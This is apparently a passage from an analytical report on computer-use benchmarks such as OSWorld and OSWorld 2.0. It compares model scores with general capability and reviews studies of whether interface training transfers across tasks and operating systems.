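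Researchers could use OSWorld's errors as a sharper test. Epoch AI found tasks with wrong reference answers, and a model that often gave those wrong answers would probably have learned from the test or a close copy of it. Researchers could also write new tasks, some for OSWorld's programs and some for programs that few developers train on. If Holo3 did badly on both, it would have learned little beyond the original tasks. If it did badly only with the unfamiliar programs, its skill would be real but limited to familiar ones.

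### Longer tasks and unfamiliar software

OSWorld 2.0 would be a harder test of small models. *OSWorld2.0*, the paper that introduced it, argues that earlier benchmarks are shorter and simpler than real computer work. If an OSWorld task took ten steps and any mistake meant failure, Holo3's score of 80.4% would mean it gets each step right 97.8% of the time. At that rate, it would complete only 0.4% of tasks with 250 steps, the typical length in OSWorld 2.0.

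The calculation is far too pessimistic for strong models. Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of OSWorld 2.0's tasks, which would be almost impossible if every mistake caused the task to fail. Long tasks therefore depend heavily on noticing mistakes and recovering from them, and a score on short tasks is weak evidence of that ability. Results from the OpenCUA models raise doubts about whether they have it. Wang and colleagues tested the model built on Qwen2-VL-7B in 16 runs with no deliberate randomness, from starting states that differed only in details such as the date. It solved 20.1% of OSWorld's tasks in a single run but 38.6% in at least one of the 16, so trivial differences often decided whether it succeeded.

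Writing code can shorten long tasks. In *OpenGCUA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight frontier models on part of OSWorld 2.0 with a harness that let them combine clicks with code. The models needed 53% fewer steps on average than with clicks alone, and their partial scores rose by 19.6 points. A specialised model that can only click and type can't shorten tasks this way, however accurately it clicks.

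H Company has moved in the same direction. In July 2026, its *Computer-use Agents* (2026) still presented Holo as an alternative to general-purpose models that might not be good enough at using a screen. In September it released Holo4, which can click, write code and call other programs in a single run (Theillard, *Holo4*, 2026). H Company suggests starting with the 35-billion-parameter version, which again has 3 billion active parameters, but recommends a 27-billion-parameter version for complex tasks and "novel environments". The second model's name gives no separate figure for active parameters, so it probably uses all 27 billion for every token, nine times as many as the first. If so, the amount of computation per token may matter most on unfamiliar software, which OSWorld hardly tests.

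## Frontier models of 2026 and longer tasks

Developers now build computer use into their general models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4 and Google with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The Decoder reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash can operate browsers, desktops and phones, and combine this with web search, maps and calls to other programs.

Strong general models without interface training, such as o3 apparently was, are becoming rarer. This should strengthen the link between computer-use scores and general capability. It also makes the effect of interface training harder to separate from that of general capability. For example, nobody outside Google can compare Gemini 3.5 Flash with a copy that had no interface training.

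### The top of OSWorld-Verified

The best models now have similar scores. The table combines results from the maintainers' runs, as copied by Yutori, with figures that The Decoder, Steel.dev and Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026) collected from developers' reports.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 86.1% | Developer's report |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Maintainers' run |
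| Kimi K3 | 84.8% | Developer's report |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | Maintainers' run |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | Developer's report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 80.7% | Maintainers' run |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | Developer's report |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.4% | Developer's report |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | Developer's report |

These ten models from six companies score within 10 points of each other. In July 2025, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were 18 points apart.

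Seven models released in 2026 have both an ECI and an OSWorld-Verified score above 70% from the benchmark's maintainers. The three with the highest ECIs (Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark 1.1) rank in the same order on both measures. The order of the other four is reversed. From highest to lowest ECI, they are Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3, but their OSWorld-Verified scores rise from 72.1% to 75.2%.

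Using the higher score that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got with Anthropic's revised harness removes half of the reversals. The other reversals involve models within about 2 points of each other.

A high score on OSWorld-Verified also doesn't reliably predict performance on other desktop work. Qwen3.8-Max has the highest score in the table, but it solved only 3 of the 48 Linux tasks in Shen and colleagues' OS-Omni, where Claude Opus 5.5 solved 41. This low score may come from a harness that suited the model badly, so it doesn't prove that Alibaba tuned the model for OSWorld.

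### What faulty tasks do to a close ranking

Epoch AI found serious errors in roughly a tenth of OSWorld-Verified's tasks. If every agent failed a tenth of the tasks because of such errors, the highest possible score would be 90%. Claude Fable 5's score of 86.0% would then mean that it solved 95.6% of the sound tasks, and Muse Spark 1.1's 80.7% would mean that it solved 89.7%. Muse Spark 1.1 would have failed 10.3% of the sound tasks, more than twice Claude Fable 5's 4.4%. In the published scores, its failure rate is only about 1.4 times as high (19.3% against 14.0%).

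Faulty tasks can also make scores depend partly on luck. If an agent passes each of 36 faulty tasks half the time, depending on how it approaches them, two equally good models will typically differ by about 4 tasks, or 1.2 points. The 0.1-point gap between Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Fable 5 is then meaningless. Claude Fable 5's lead of 2.6 points over Claude Opus 5 is more likely to be real.

The highest achievable score is probably a little above 90%, because an agentic framework from the company Intelligence Indeed reached 90.2% in the maintainers' tests. Some faulty tasks must therefore be passable, perhaps because their checking scripts are too lax. Still, the best models have little room left to improve, so restriction of range is likely to weaken the correlation between scores and general capability.

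### How OSWorld 2.0 makes tasks harder

Longer tasks could separate the models again. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent must submit an expense claim through an old-fashioned company portal. It has to read the reimbursement rules, find the right amounts in messy receipts, and match them to emails and bank charges. It also needs employee details that appear only in an earlier report. While it works, a new email may arrive that changes what it should claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, it should ask the user before submitting.

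Trained annotators designed about 90% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, mostly from online discussions, tutorials and their own work. For 69.6% of the tasks, a skilled person needs more than an hour. Two other annotators completed each task to check that it was solvable and fairly scored. Scripts award most of the credit, and AI judges award the remaining 11.5%, for example by checking whether an edited image meets the visual requirements. The agent can earn credit for checkpoints in any order.

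### Completed tasks and partial scores

The next table gives both kinds of score with a budget of 500 steps, from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page.

| Model | Tasks completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (best run) | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 26.9% | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
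| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% |

Claude Opus 4.8 held the record of 20.6% when the benchmark came out in June 2026, and Claude Opus 5 has since more than doubled it. But Snorkel AI lists a second run of Claude Opus 5, with the same reasoning and tool settings, that scored 31.4% and 68.3%. Snorkel AI doesn't explain why the two runs differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

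Partial scores and the number of completed tasks can rank models differently. GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 has a higher partial score than GPT-5.5 because it completed more tasks. On the tasks they did not complete, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 earned almost the same average credit, 42% and 43%.

Newer models have mainly partial scores. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.6% for Claude Opus 5, all labelled partial.

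These partial scores are easy to mistake for success rates. One run of Claude Opus 5 had a partial score of 73.1% but completed only a third of the tasks. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reports that Simular's agent Sai scored 73%, and concludes that it could handle about three quarters of such tasks without human help. That 73% is probably also a partial score, because the article compares it with the partial scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

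OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. This result is a poor substitute for a computer-use score, because graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the benchmark's public tasks.

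### Why agents fail on long tasks

The failure analysis in *OSWorld 2.0* suggests that long tasks depend heavily on general abilities. The strongest agents of June 2026 could usually click and write code well enough. They failed because they forgot requirements, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked the user, or submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort on correcting mistakes.

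In a purchase-order task, for example, messages arrive in a team chat while the agent is working and change the rules for what it may buy. Two models made mistakes that better clicking would not have prevented. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file's underlying code directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 worked through the program's visible interface and kept the spreadsheet intact, but missed one person's approval.

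GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, files and direct requests to programs, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort almost evenly between these methods and the graphical interface. A good score on OSWorld 2.0 can therefore come partly from coding ability, as it could on the first OSWorld.

Some of the difficulties are specific to interfaces. In a hotel-booking task, a pop-up keeps moving across the page. The agent sees the close button in a screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. A person would close the pop-up easily. Only six of the 108 tasks involve a continuously changing screen, but 45 require visual or spatial precision, such as rebuilding a part from an engineering drawing.

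These difficulties weaken the relationship between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for agents. Completion rates still fall as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and no model completed any that take more than 163 minutes. But only 11% of the tasks that people can do in under half an hour were easy for the agents. METR found that human completion time was the main factor in agents' success on software tasks, but *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that this pattern applies only partly to computer use.

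### Whether longer tasks restore the link

The seven 2026 models discussed above all have OSWorld 2.0 scores, so both benchmarks can be compared with the ECI for the same group. The last column comes from Yutori.

| Model | ECI | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 86.0% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.59 | 83.4% | 70.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.33 | 80.7% | 47.3% |
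| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 152.16 | 72.1% | 41.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.00 | 73.1% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 148.30 | 73.3% | 21.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 147.76 | 75.2% | 22.3% |
| Rank correlation with the ECI | – | 0.64 | 0.86 |

The correlation is higher on the longer tasks, mainly because of Claude Sonnet 4.6. It came last of the seven models on OSWorld-Verified, but on OSWorld 2.0 it scored nearly twice as high as the three models below it in the table. It is also the oldest of the seven, so newer models being better at everything cannot explain its result.

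The scores are also much further apart on OSWorld 2.0, where they range over 49 points, compared with 14 on OSWorld-Verified. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by less than half a point on OSWorld-Verified but by 8 points on OSWorld 2.0.

This weakly supports the idea that scores on longer tasks follow general capability more closely, but seven models are too few to establish it. The approximate 95% ranges for the correlations are 0.3 to 0.98 for OSWorld 2.0 and −0.2 to 0.94 for OSWorld-Verified, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 are within a point of each other on OSWorld 2.0, and depending on their true order, the correlation there could be anywhere from 0.82 to 0.96. The ECI also includes results from both benchmarks.

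The test conditions may account for part of the 19-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3. Claude models used Anthropic's own computer-use commands, while the other three had to write Python code for their clicks. Qwen 3.7 Plus also ran without extended reasoning, and MiniMax M3 could write only half as much per turn as the others.

Some models have also improved very quickly on the long tasks. MiniMax M3.1 Flash has a partial score of 62.0%, up from 22.3% for MiniMax M3. Muse Spark rose from 44.1% in version 1.2 to 69.6% in version 1.3. Gains this large between neighbouring versions are hard to attribute to general capability alone. MiniMax M3.1 Flash could take several actions per step and MiniMax M3 could not, but allowing this added only 5.5 points for Claude Opus 4.8. Developers have probably begun to train for this kind of work. XLANG Lab says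 OpenAI and Meta already used the benchmark to evaluate GPT-5.6 and Muse Spark 1.1.

### A small specialised model on OSWorld 2.0

At least one specialised model has an OSWorld 2.0 score, and it does not fit the pattern. In August 2026 Yutori, the company that publishes the copied leaderboards, released Navigator n2, a computer-use model with 27 billion parameters. Yutori reports a partial score of 65.2% on OSWorld 2.0, almost the same as Claude Fable 5's 66.1%, and 85.3% on OSWorld-Verified.

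Navigator n2 has no ECI, but a model of its size is unlikely to match Claude Fable 5 in general capability. If we assume it has a lower ECI than the seven models above, adding it would reduce the rank correlation for OSWorld 2.0 from 0.86 to 0.55. On longer tasks, computer-use scores may again follow general capability for general models, but not for models trained mainly on interfaces.

Yutori used computer-use agents to produce the training material. The agents explored real programs to find out what they could do in them, and Yutori based new tasks on what they found. For each task, Yutori created a check of the final state, then had agents attempt the task to expose mistakes in the check. This process produced more than 10,000 tasks across hundreds of applications in two months.

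Yutori trained the model with both imitation and reinforcement learning. When the model could solve a task reliably, Yutori moved the task to the imitation stage and used harder ones for reinforcement learning. The company also tried self-distillation, in which a model serves as its own teacher. This worked well on tasks the model had never solved, where ordinary reinforcement learning has no successes to learn from.

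Navigator n2 can click, run commands and write code, and Yutori trained it to choose among these. This may be why it handles long tasks better than earlier specialised models would have. Its partial score rose from 45.5% with 150 steps to 62.0% with 300, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 46.7% to 49.5%.

All of the results for Navigator n2 come from Yutori, which gives no figure for tasks completed in full. The two months of task creation fell mostly after the release of OSWorld 2.0, so the company could have aimed its training at similar work. Navigator n2's 83.1% on MacAgentBench suggests that its skill extends beyond Linux, but Yutori measured that score too.

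### Clicking and planning in OSWorld-Pro

A final score doesn't show whether an agent failed by missing a button or by choosing the wrong one. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which an agent can attempt only after completing the previous ones. Some tasks involve rarely tested programs, some require at least four applications, and some run on unfamiliar versions of Linux. People labelled more than 67,000 steps from recorded attempts, noting what each step was for and whether it helped.

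An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, then applied the same labels to new attempts. Its labels for whether an agent had completed a subgoal matched the human labels 94.1% of the time, close to the 95.6% for a second person. An agent passes a task if it completes every feasible subgoal. The last two columns of the table give the share of steps of each kind that made progress.

| Model | Tasks passed | Clicks | Keyboard actions |
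|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 92.5% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 86.9% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | 84.7% | 73.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 41.9% | 54.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 32.1% | 82.7% | 79.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 39.0% | 78.2% |

The first five models are too close to rank. The 2-point gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 amounts to six of the 305 tasks, and the judge's mistakes could account for that many.

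MiniMax M3 seems to click inaccurately. Its keyboard actions made progress slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but its clicks made progress less than half as often as Sol's. Wang and colleagues found that it frequently missed its target, for example by clicking beside the button when trying to close a window.

Qwen 3.8 27B failed for a different reason. Its clicks were almost as productive as GPT-5.6 Luna's, yet it passed fewer than half as many tasks. It evidently had trouble deciding what to do or finishing long tasks, much as Qwen2.5-VL-72B did a year earlier.

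Among the strongest models, more accurate pointing no longer seems to raise the share of tasks passed by much. From Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8, the productive share of clicks rose by 6 percentage points, and the productive share of drags and pointer movements rose from 41.0% to 74.3%, but the share of tasks passed rose by only 1 point. The newer model mainly improved by taking fewer steps, an average of 67 per task instead of 99.

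Strong models also waste steps for reasons that have little to do with how accurately they click. Claude Opus 5 once spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal. When a subgoal was impossible, Opus 5 stopped after an average of 9.5 steps, while Claude Sonnet 5 continued for about 40.

These step-by-step figures are less reliable than the task scores. The judge was clearly worse than people at deciding whether a step had made progress. An accurate click on the wrong button also counts as no progress, just like a miss, so the share of productive clicks depends on both planning and clicking accuracy.

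MiniMax M3's result also needs explaining, since it solved 75.2% of OSWorld-Verified with the same kinds of action. The harness may have misread some of its coordinates, but that alone would not obviously explain why it passed 40.2% of the tasks with uncommon programs and only 10.1% of those on unfamiliar versions of Linux, when GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well on both. MiniMax M3 may have learned to click mainly from the standard Ubuntu desktop that OSWorld uses.

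## One underlying ability or many skills trained at once

Computer-use scores may rise along with other scores because one ability drives them all, or because developers train many separate skills at the same time. Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis of the Claude component, calls these the "deep" world and the "contingent" world. In the deep world, developers can only raise the one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, each ability takes its own unrelated work, which developers do because customers want models with many abilities.

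AI has at times looked like a set of separately trained skills and at other times like one underlying ability. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of fairly unfiltered web text, yet they beat specialised systems on many language tasks. Burnham notes that benchmark scores look about the same in either case, so it takes training experiments to tell which is true.

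### The argument for one ability

The case for the deep world rests on three premises:

1. Models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on most others, even when the tasks seem unrelated.
2. Skills that developers trained separately would not line up so closely.
3. Operating a computer depends on the same ability as the other benchmarks.

If all three hold, OSWorld scores should rise with general capability even without interface training. A model should also handle unfamiliar software about as well as unfamiliar reasoning problems.

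In Epoch AI's analysis, the general component explained only about half the variation in benchmark scores. Burnham says most of the rest looks like noise. That is less reassuring for computer use than for other subjects, because the only other component that stood out gave OSWorld a large weight.

Skills that are trained separately could also improve together. Companies have reason to work on the same skills because they compete for the same customers and report results on the same benchmarks. But this doesn't easily explain why early language models improved at many tasks that nobody had trained them for.

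o3 is the hardest case to explain if computer use depends on the same ability. Its score more than doubled when a small model did the clicking, which is a fair reason to think o3 had the ability all along. But that explanation also implies that clicking needed separate training.

### The argument for many separate skills

The contingent explanation also has three premises:

1. Training a model for one skill does little for its other skills.
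2. Developers train for many skills at once, because customers want all of them.
3. Developers with more money and computing power can do more of every kind of training, so their models score higher on everything.

On this view, computer-use scores rise only when someone pays for interface training, and each new kind of software may need its own training. Burnham writes that "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for."

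In experiments described below, mathematics training improved web and phone agents, which is evidence against the claim that skills don't carry over. Someone who holds the contingent view can answer that the gains were only a few points and that every model in those experiments also had interface training.

Developers invest heavily in training environments for particular industries. Burnham points out that practice in those environments might also improve a model at many other things, so the investment doesn't prove the skills are separate. A possible reply is that a developer who saw such broad gains would have less reason to keep paying for environments in one industry after another.

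If spending alone determined what models can do, companies with different priorities should produce models with very different strengths. In Epoch AI's data, such differences are barely distinguishable from chance, but this may be because companies copy each other's priorities. Burnham still counts the distinct pattern in Claude models' scores as slight evidence that strengths depend on what companies train for, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

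### General capability as a limit on what training can add

The two explanations can also be combined. General capability may set how much a model can gain from interface training, while the training decides how much of that potential shows in its score. A simple version is

score = potential × share of the potential that training has brought out.

Suppose model A could reach 80% with thorough interface training and model B could reach 50%. If A has reached 30% of its potential and B has reached 90%, A scores 24% and B scores 45%. With training as good as B's, A would score 72%. The numbers are invented, but o3 and the weaker models that beat it would fit this pattern.

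This view predicts that general capability and computer use correlate weakly across models with different amounts of interface training, and strongly across models with the same amount. It also predicts that the same training improves computer use more in a more capable model.

Researchers can explain away any low score by saying that the model has the "potential" but lacked the training. To avoid this, they have to measure potential by giving every model the same training.

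### The train-before-test study

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this for ordinary language benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They suspected that benchmarks rank models differently because developers have prepared their models for some tests better than for others, and they asked whether equal preparation would remove these differences.

The study used 61 openly available models from six families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi), ranging from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The 24 benchmarks covered language understanding, common sense, general questions, science, mathematics and medicine. Most were multiple-choice, and each came with at least 1,000 training examples.

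The researchers first tested every model without changing it. They then fine-tuned a copy of each model on each benchmark's training examples, which produced 61 × 24 = 1,464 fine-tuned models. Each copy went through the examples five times at each of three learning rates, which control how much a model changes at every update. They kept the version that scored best on a separate validation set and tested it on the benchmark.

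They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.52 means the benchmarks agree on 76% of pairs, and a τ of 0.76 means they agree on 88%.

| Measure | Models tested as they were | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average τ between two benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average τ between NQ-Open (factual questions) and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
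| τ between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Variation explained by the first component | 70% | 86% |
| The same, for Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Agreement rose after fine-tuning for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Before fine-tuning, even the two mathematics benchmarks ranked more than a fifth of model pairs differently, so testing the same subject did not guarantee a similar ranking.

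After fine-tuning, the table of scores was close to rank one once each benchmark's average was subtracted. This means that multiplying one number for each model by one number for each benchmark approximately reproduces how far each score is from the benchmark's average. A model's number also tended to be higher when its original training used more computation.

Fine-tuning might have created this agreement by making the models more alike. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts text, on text from 2025 that was too recent for any of the models to have seen. Among base models, the perplexity ranking before fine-tuning already agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78. Among models already trained to follow instructions, τ was only 0.51, perhaps because that training makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

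The choice of benchmarks may have increased the agreement between rankings. The researchers excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Equal training seems least likely to make rankings agree in those cases. The models also differed enormously in size, which makes high agreement easier to reach, although this applies to the scores before fine-tuning too.

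### How far the result applies to computer use

The study supports the combined view for short text questions. Differences in preparation caused much of the disagreement between rankings, and a single factor accounted for most of what remained. But none of the study's 24 benchmarks involved operating a computer.

A desktop task requires a series of actions, each of which changes what the model sees next, rather than the single answer a multiple-choice question needs. The models in the study could also read their questions equally well, whereas interface models differ in how they process images. A model that receives screenshots at too low a resolution to make out small buttons may not gain much from more training. Equal interface training could therefore leave larger differences between models than equal fine-tuning did in the study.

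An experiment in *ANCHOR* (2026) comes closer. It applied one method of generating interface training data to three general models of similar size. The method creates new practice sessions by branching off from points in existing ones. The table shows the models' success rates on WindowsAgentArena.

| Base model | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.07% | 30.76% | 7.7 |
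| GLM-4.1V-9B | 5.49% | 16.30% | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.39% | 15.22% | 10.8 |

The strongest model stayed well ahead but gained the least. On OSWorld, too, Qwen3-VL-8B rose by less than 4 points, to 20.56%, while GLM-4.1V-9B rose by 6.5 points, to 7.01%. The simple formula predicts the opposite for models that start without interface training.

However, Alibaba had probably already trained Qwen3-VL-8B on interfaces. If so, the model had less left to gain from the extra training, and its lead afterward could reflect either greater general capability or that head start. Three models are too few to tell which.

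### Transfer between operating systems

The OpenCUA experiments suggest that training on one operating system helps on another more than it would if computer use consisted of many narrow skills. Epoch AI appears to cite them as evidence of this transfer. Wang and colleagues varied the amount of training data from Ubuntu and from Windows and Mac, and averaged the results over three benchmarks. Going from 3,000 to 10,000 Ubuntu sessions raised the average score by 72%, and going from 3,000 to 14,000 Windows and Mac sessions raised it by 125%.

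These gains amount to roughly 37% and 44% for each doubling of the data. The Windows and Mac sessions had an advantage because two of the three benchmarks use those systems. Training on the same kind of system as the test helped less on WindowsAgentArena than on OSWorld. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge of particular programs carries over even when the operating system looks different.

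*OS-Helix* shows more clearly what fails to transfer. Its 27-billion-parameter model was trained to combine clicks with code on Ubuntu, with no Windows data. On WindowsAgentArena, it scored 57.95%, only 1.5 points above the 56.41% scored by the same model without that training. It often chose the right strategy but then wrote Bash-style commands, used on Linux, that did not work on Windows.

Transfer from web pages to desktop programs seems to involve habits more than knowledge. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) reports that training on artificial websites improved results in every category of OSWorld tasks. In one task, the agent had to change the language of VS Code to Arabic. The original model scrolled through part of the list, concluded that Arabic wasn't visible and gave up after 5 steps. The trained model kept going for 15 steps, typing the name, clearing the box and trying again until it found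 the option. *InfiniteWeb* chose its examples from tasks that the original model failed and the trained model passed in every run, so they show how transfer can work but not how often it does.

Moving from desktops to phones appears to be harder. *UI-MOPD* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that trained on desktop sessions and solved 35.8% of OSWorld but none of the 117 tasks in MobileWorld. MobileWorld is difficult even for GUI-Owl-32B, which handles both kinds of device but solved only 5.5%. The desktop model may also have failed because it had never learned the commands for taps and swipes, which would be a much smaller gap than not understanding phone apps.

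Training on one phone platform helps more on another phone platform than on websites. *TransBench* (2025) reports that 5,000 Android examples raised a model's accuracy on iOS by 4.96%, slightly more than the 4.42% from 5,000 iOS examples. Neither set was a good substitute for web data when the model was tested on websites.

### Browser practice in UI-TARS-2

ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning on interface tasks, most of them in a browser. The model's score on the web benchmark Online-Mind2Web rose from 83.7% to 88.2%. Its scores also rose from 43.0% to 47.5% on the desktop benchmark OSWorld and from 64.6% to 73.3% on the phone benchmark AndroidWorld, although the training didn't focus mainly on desktops or phones.

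The gain on phones was nearly twice the gain on the web, where the score had less room to rise. But the model had already learned from a large amount of interface data before reinforcement learning began, so browser practice may have made its existing skills more reliable without teaching it anything new about phones.

How ByteDance built the final model makes the cause harder to identify. It trained separate versions for finding information, general web tasks, games and other kinds of work, then merged them by taking a weighted average of their parameters. Versions trained for other work may therefore have contributed to the desktop and phone scores. The procedure also resembles the many-skills explanation, since ByteDance trained several skills separately and then combined them.

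A second experiment in the report has a better control. Models learned to search for information, either through the graphical interface alone or with added access to tools such as a terminal. One model practised both ways, with about half as much practice in each as the models that learned only one. It still did better on purely graphical tasks than the model that had practised only those. Its practice with the tools evidently helped on the graphical tasks, but both involved searching for information, so it may have learned more about searching than about interfaces.

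ByteDance's results also offer some support for the idea that the starting model limits what training can achieve. In several games, scores stopped improving or fell during training, and ByteDance suspects that the original model's reasoning was the obstacle. In the game Gem-11, the model scored 84.9 before reinforcement learning and 63.9 afterwards, compared with 186.85 for people. A flawed training method could equally explain such a drop.

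### Mathematics and coding as preparation for interface work

In *Breaking the Data Barrier*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether other kinds of training improve computer use. They trained separate copies of Qwen2-VL-7B on up to 150,000 examples, with a different subject for each copy, and then trained every copy on the same set of about 56,000 interface examples. A control copy received only the interface examples.

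| Extra training | WebArena | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| Mathematics in text | 10.9% | 14.4% |
| Mathematics with images | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Code | 9.0% | 14.9% |
| Charts and documents | 6.2% | 15.3% |
| Understanding interface screenshots | 7.1% | 14.0% |
| Knowledge about websites | 9.5% | 9.0% |
| Mixture of mathematics and code, 300,000 examples | 9.5% | 21.2% |

Training on text-only mathematics raised both scores by about 5 points. In one task, the agent had to post a question on Reddit, and both the control and the copy trained on mathematics first went to the wrong page. The control scrolled up and down without making progress. The other copy found no submit button on the page, so it looked for another way to post and found one.

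On WebArena, training on mathematics also helped more than training on understanding interface screenshots. On AndroidWorld, the two helped almost equally. A gain of 5 points on AndroidWorld corresponds to only about six tasks, so the exact order of the subjects means little.

There are two reasons for caution. The copies with extra training also saw interface examples during that stage, which the researchers mixed in to prevent forgetting, so the control may have had less interface practice. A separate model also did the clicking for every copy, so the experiment tested planning and can't show whether training on mathematics makes a model better at clicking the right place.

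The results fit the combined view fairly well, since models with more general training improved more from the same interface examples. OpenCUA's models also benefited slightly from general text, which is consistent with that view. But no copy of Qwen2-VL-7B was trained on mathematics without interface examples, so the results don't show whether mathematics alone would also help, as the deep view implies.

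According to *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, training in other subjects helps models with mathematics, code and science because they have already read so much about these fields, but it helps little with subjects that are rare in the original training data. ByteDance says records of people operating software are rare in that data. If the survey is right, general training should help with the parts of computer use that resemble written reasoning, such as planning, and do much less for the rest.

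*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents did better in unseen environments after training in ones that gave them a lot of information and required complex planning. Adding small amounts of irrelevant material to what the agents saw also made them more robust. A desktop full of windows contains plenty of irrelevant material, so training on computer interfaces might transfer well for the same reason.

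### Whether interface training improves other skills

There is less evidence of transfer in the opposite direction, from computer use to text tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on visual tasks improved the model's results on two text benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The gains were only about 2 points, and visual tasks include much more than computer interfaces.

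Moonshot AI also found that text-only examples were enough to get the model to reason about images and use visual tools, while adding visual examples designed by people made it generalise worse. It suggests the model had already learned to connect text and images in its original training. This result would be expected if these skills came from one underlying ability, but it may depend on that earlier training on both text and images.

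ByteDance says its methods for training models to use interfaces carry over to software engineering, where its model UI-TARS-2 solved 68.7% of SWE-bench Verified. But it doesn't give the starting model's score, and it also trained the model to use terminals and other tools. The result therefore shows that one model can have both skills, but it doesn't show that interface training improved the model's coding.

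### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would compare equally trained models on software that wasn't in their training data. Burnham proposes checking whether an unusual benchmark, free of leaked answers, still correlates with general capability. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell whether a benchmark is unusual for it.

Researchers could avoid this by using about 20 open models whose training data they know to contain no interface material. The models would need to differ widely in general capability, and some should be copies of the same model trained with and without extra mathematics or code. The researchers would also write new programs with their own menus, shortcuts and file formats, use some for training and keep the others private for the test.

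Every model would first attempt the test tasks as it is, then receive the same interface sessions, and then attempt the tasks again. As in the train-before-test study, the researchers would choose the best learning rate for each model, so that nobody's favourite settings decide the ranking. The harness and step budget would stay the same throughout. The three views predict different results:

| Result | One ability | Many separate skills | General capability sets the limit |
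|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with general capability before interface training | High | Close to zero | Low |
| The same correlation after equal interface training | High | Close to zero | High |
| Effect of extra mathematics or code | Helps both before and after | No effect | Helps mainly after |

The tasks would have to be easy enough for some models to succeed before any interface training, because a low correlation is uninformative if every score is zero. Giving each model working commands and sharp screenshots would prevent some failures unrelated to ability.

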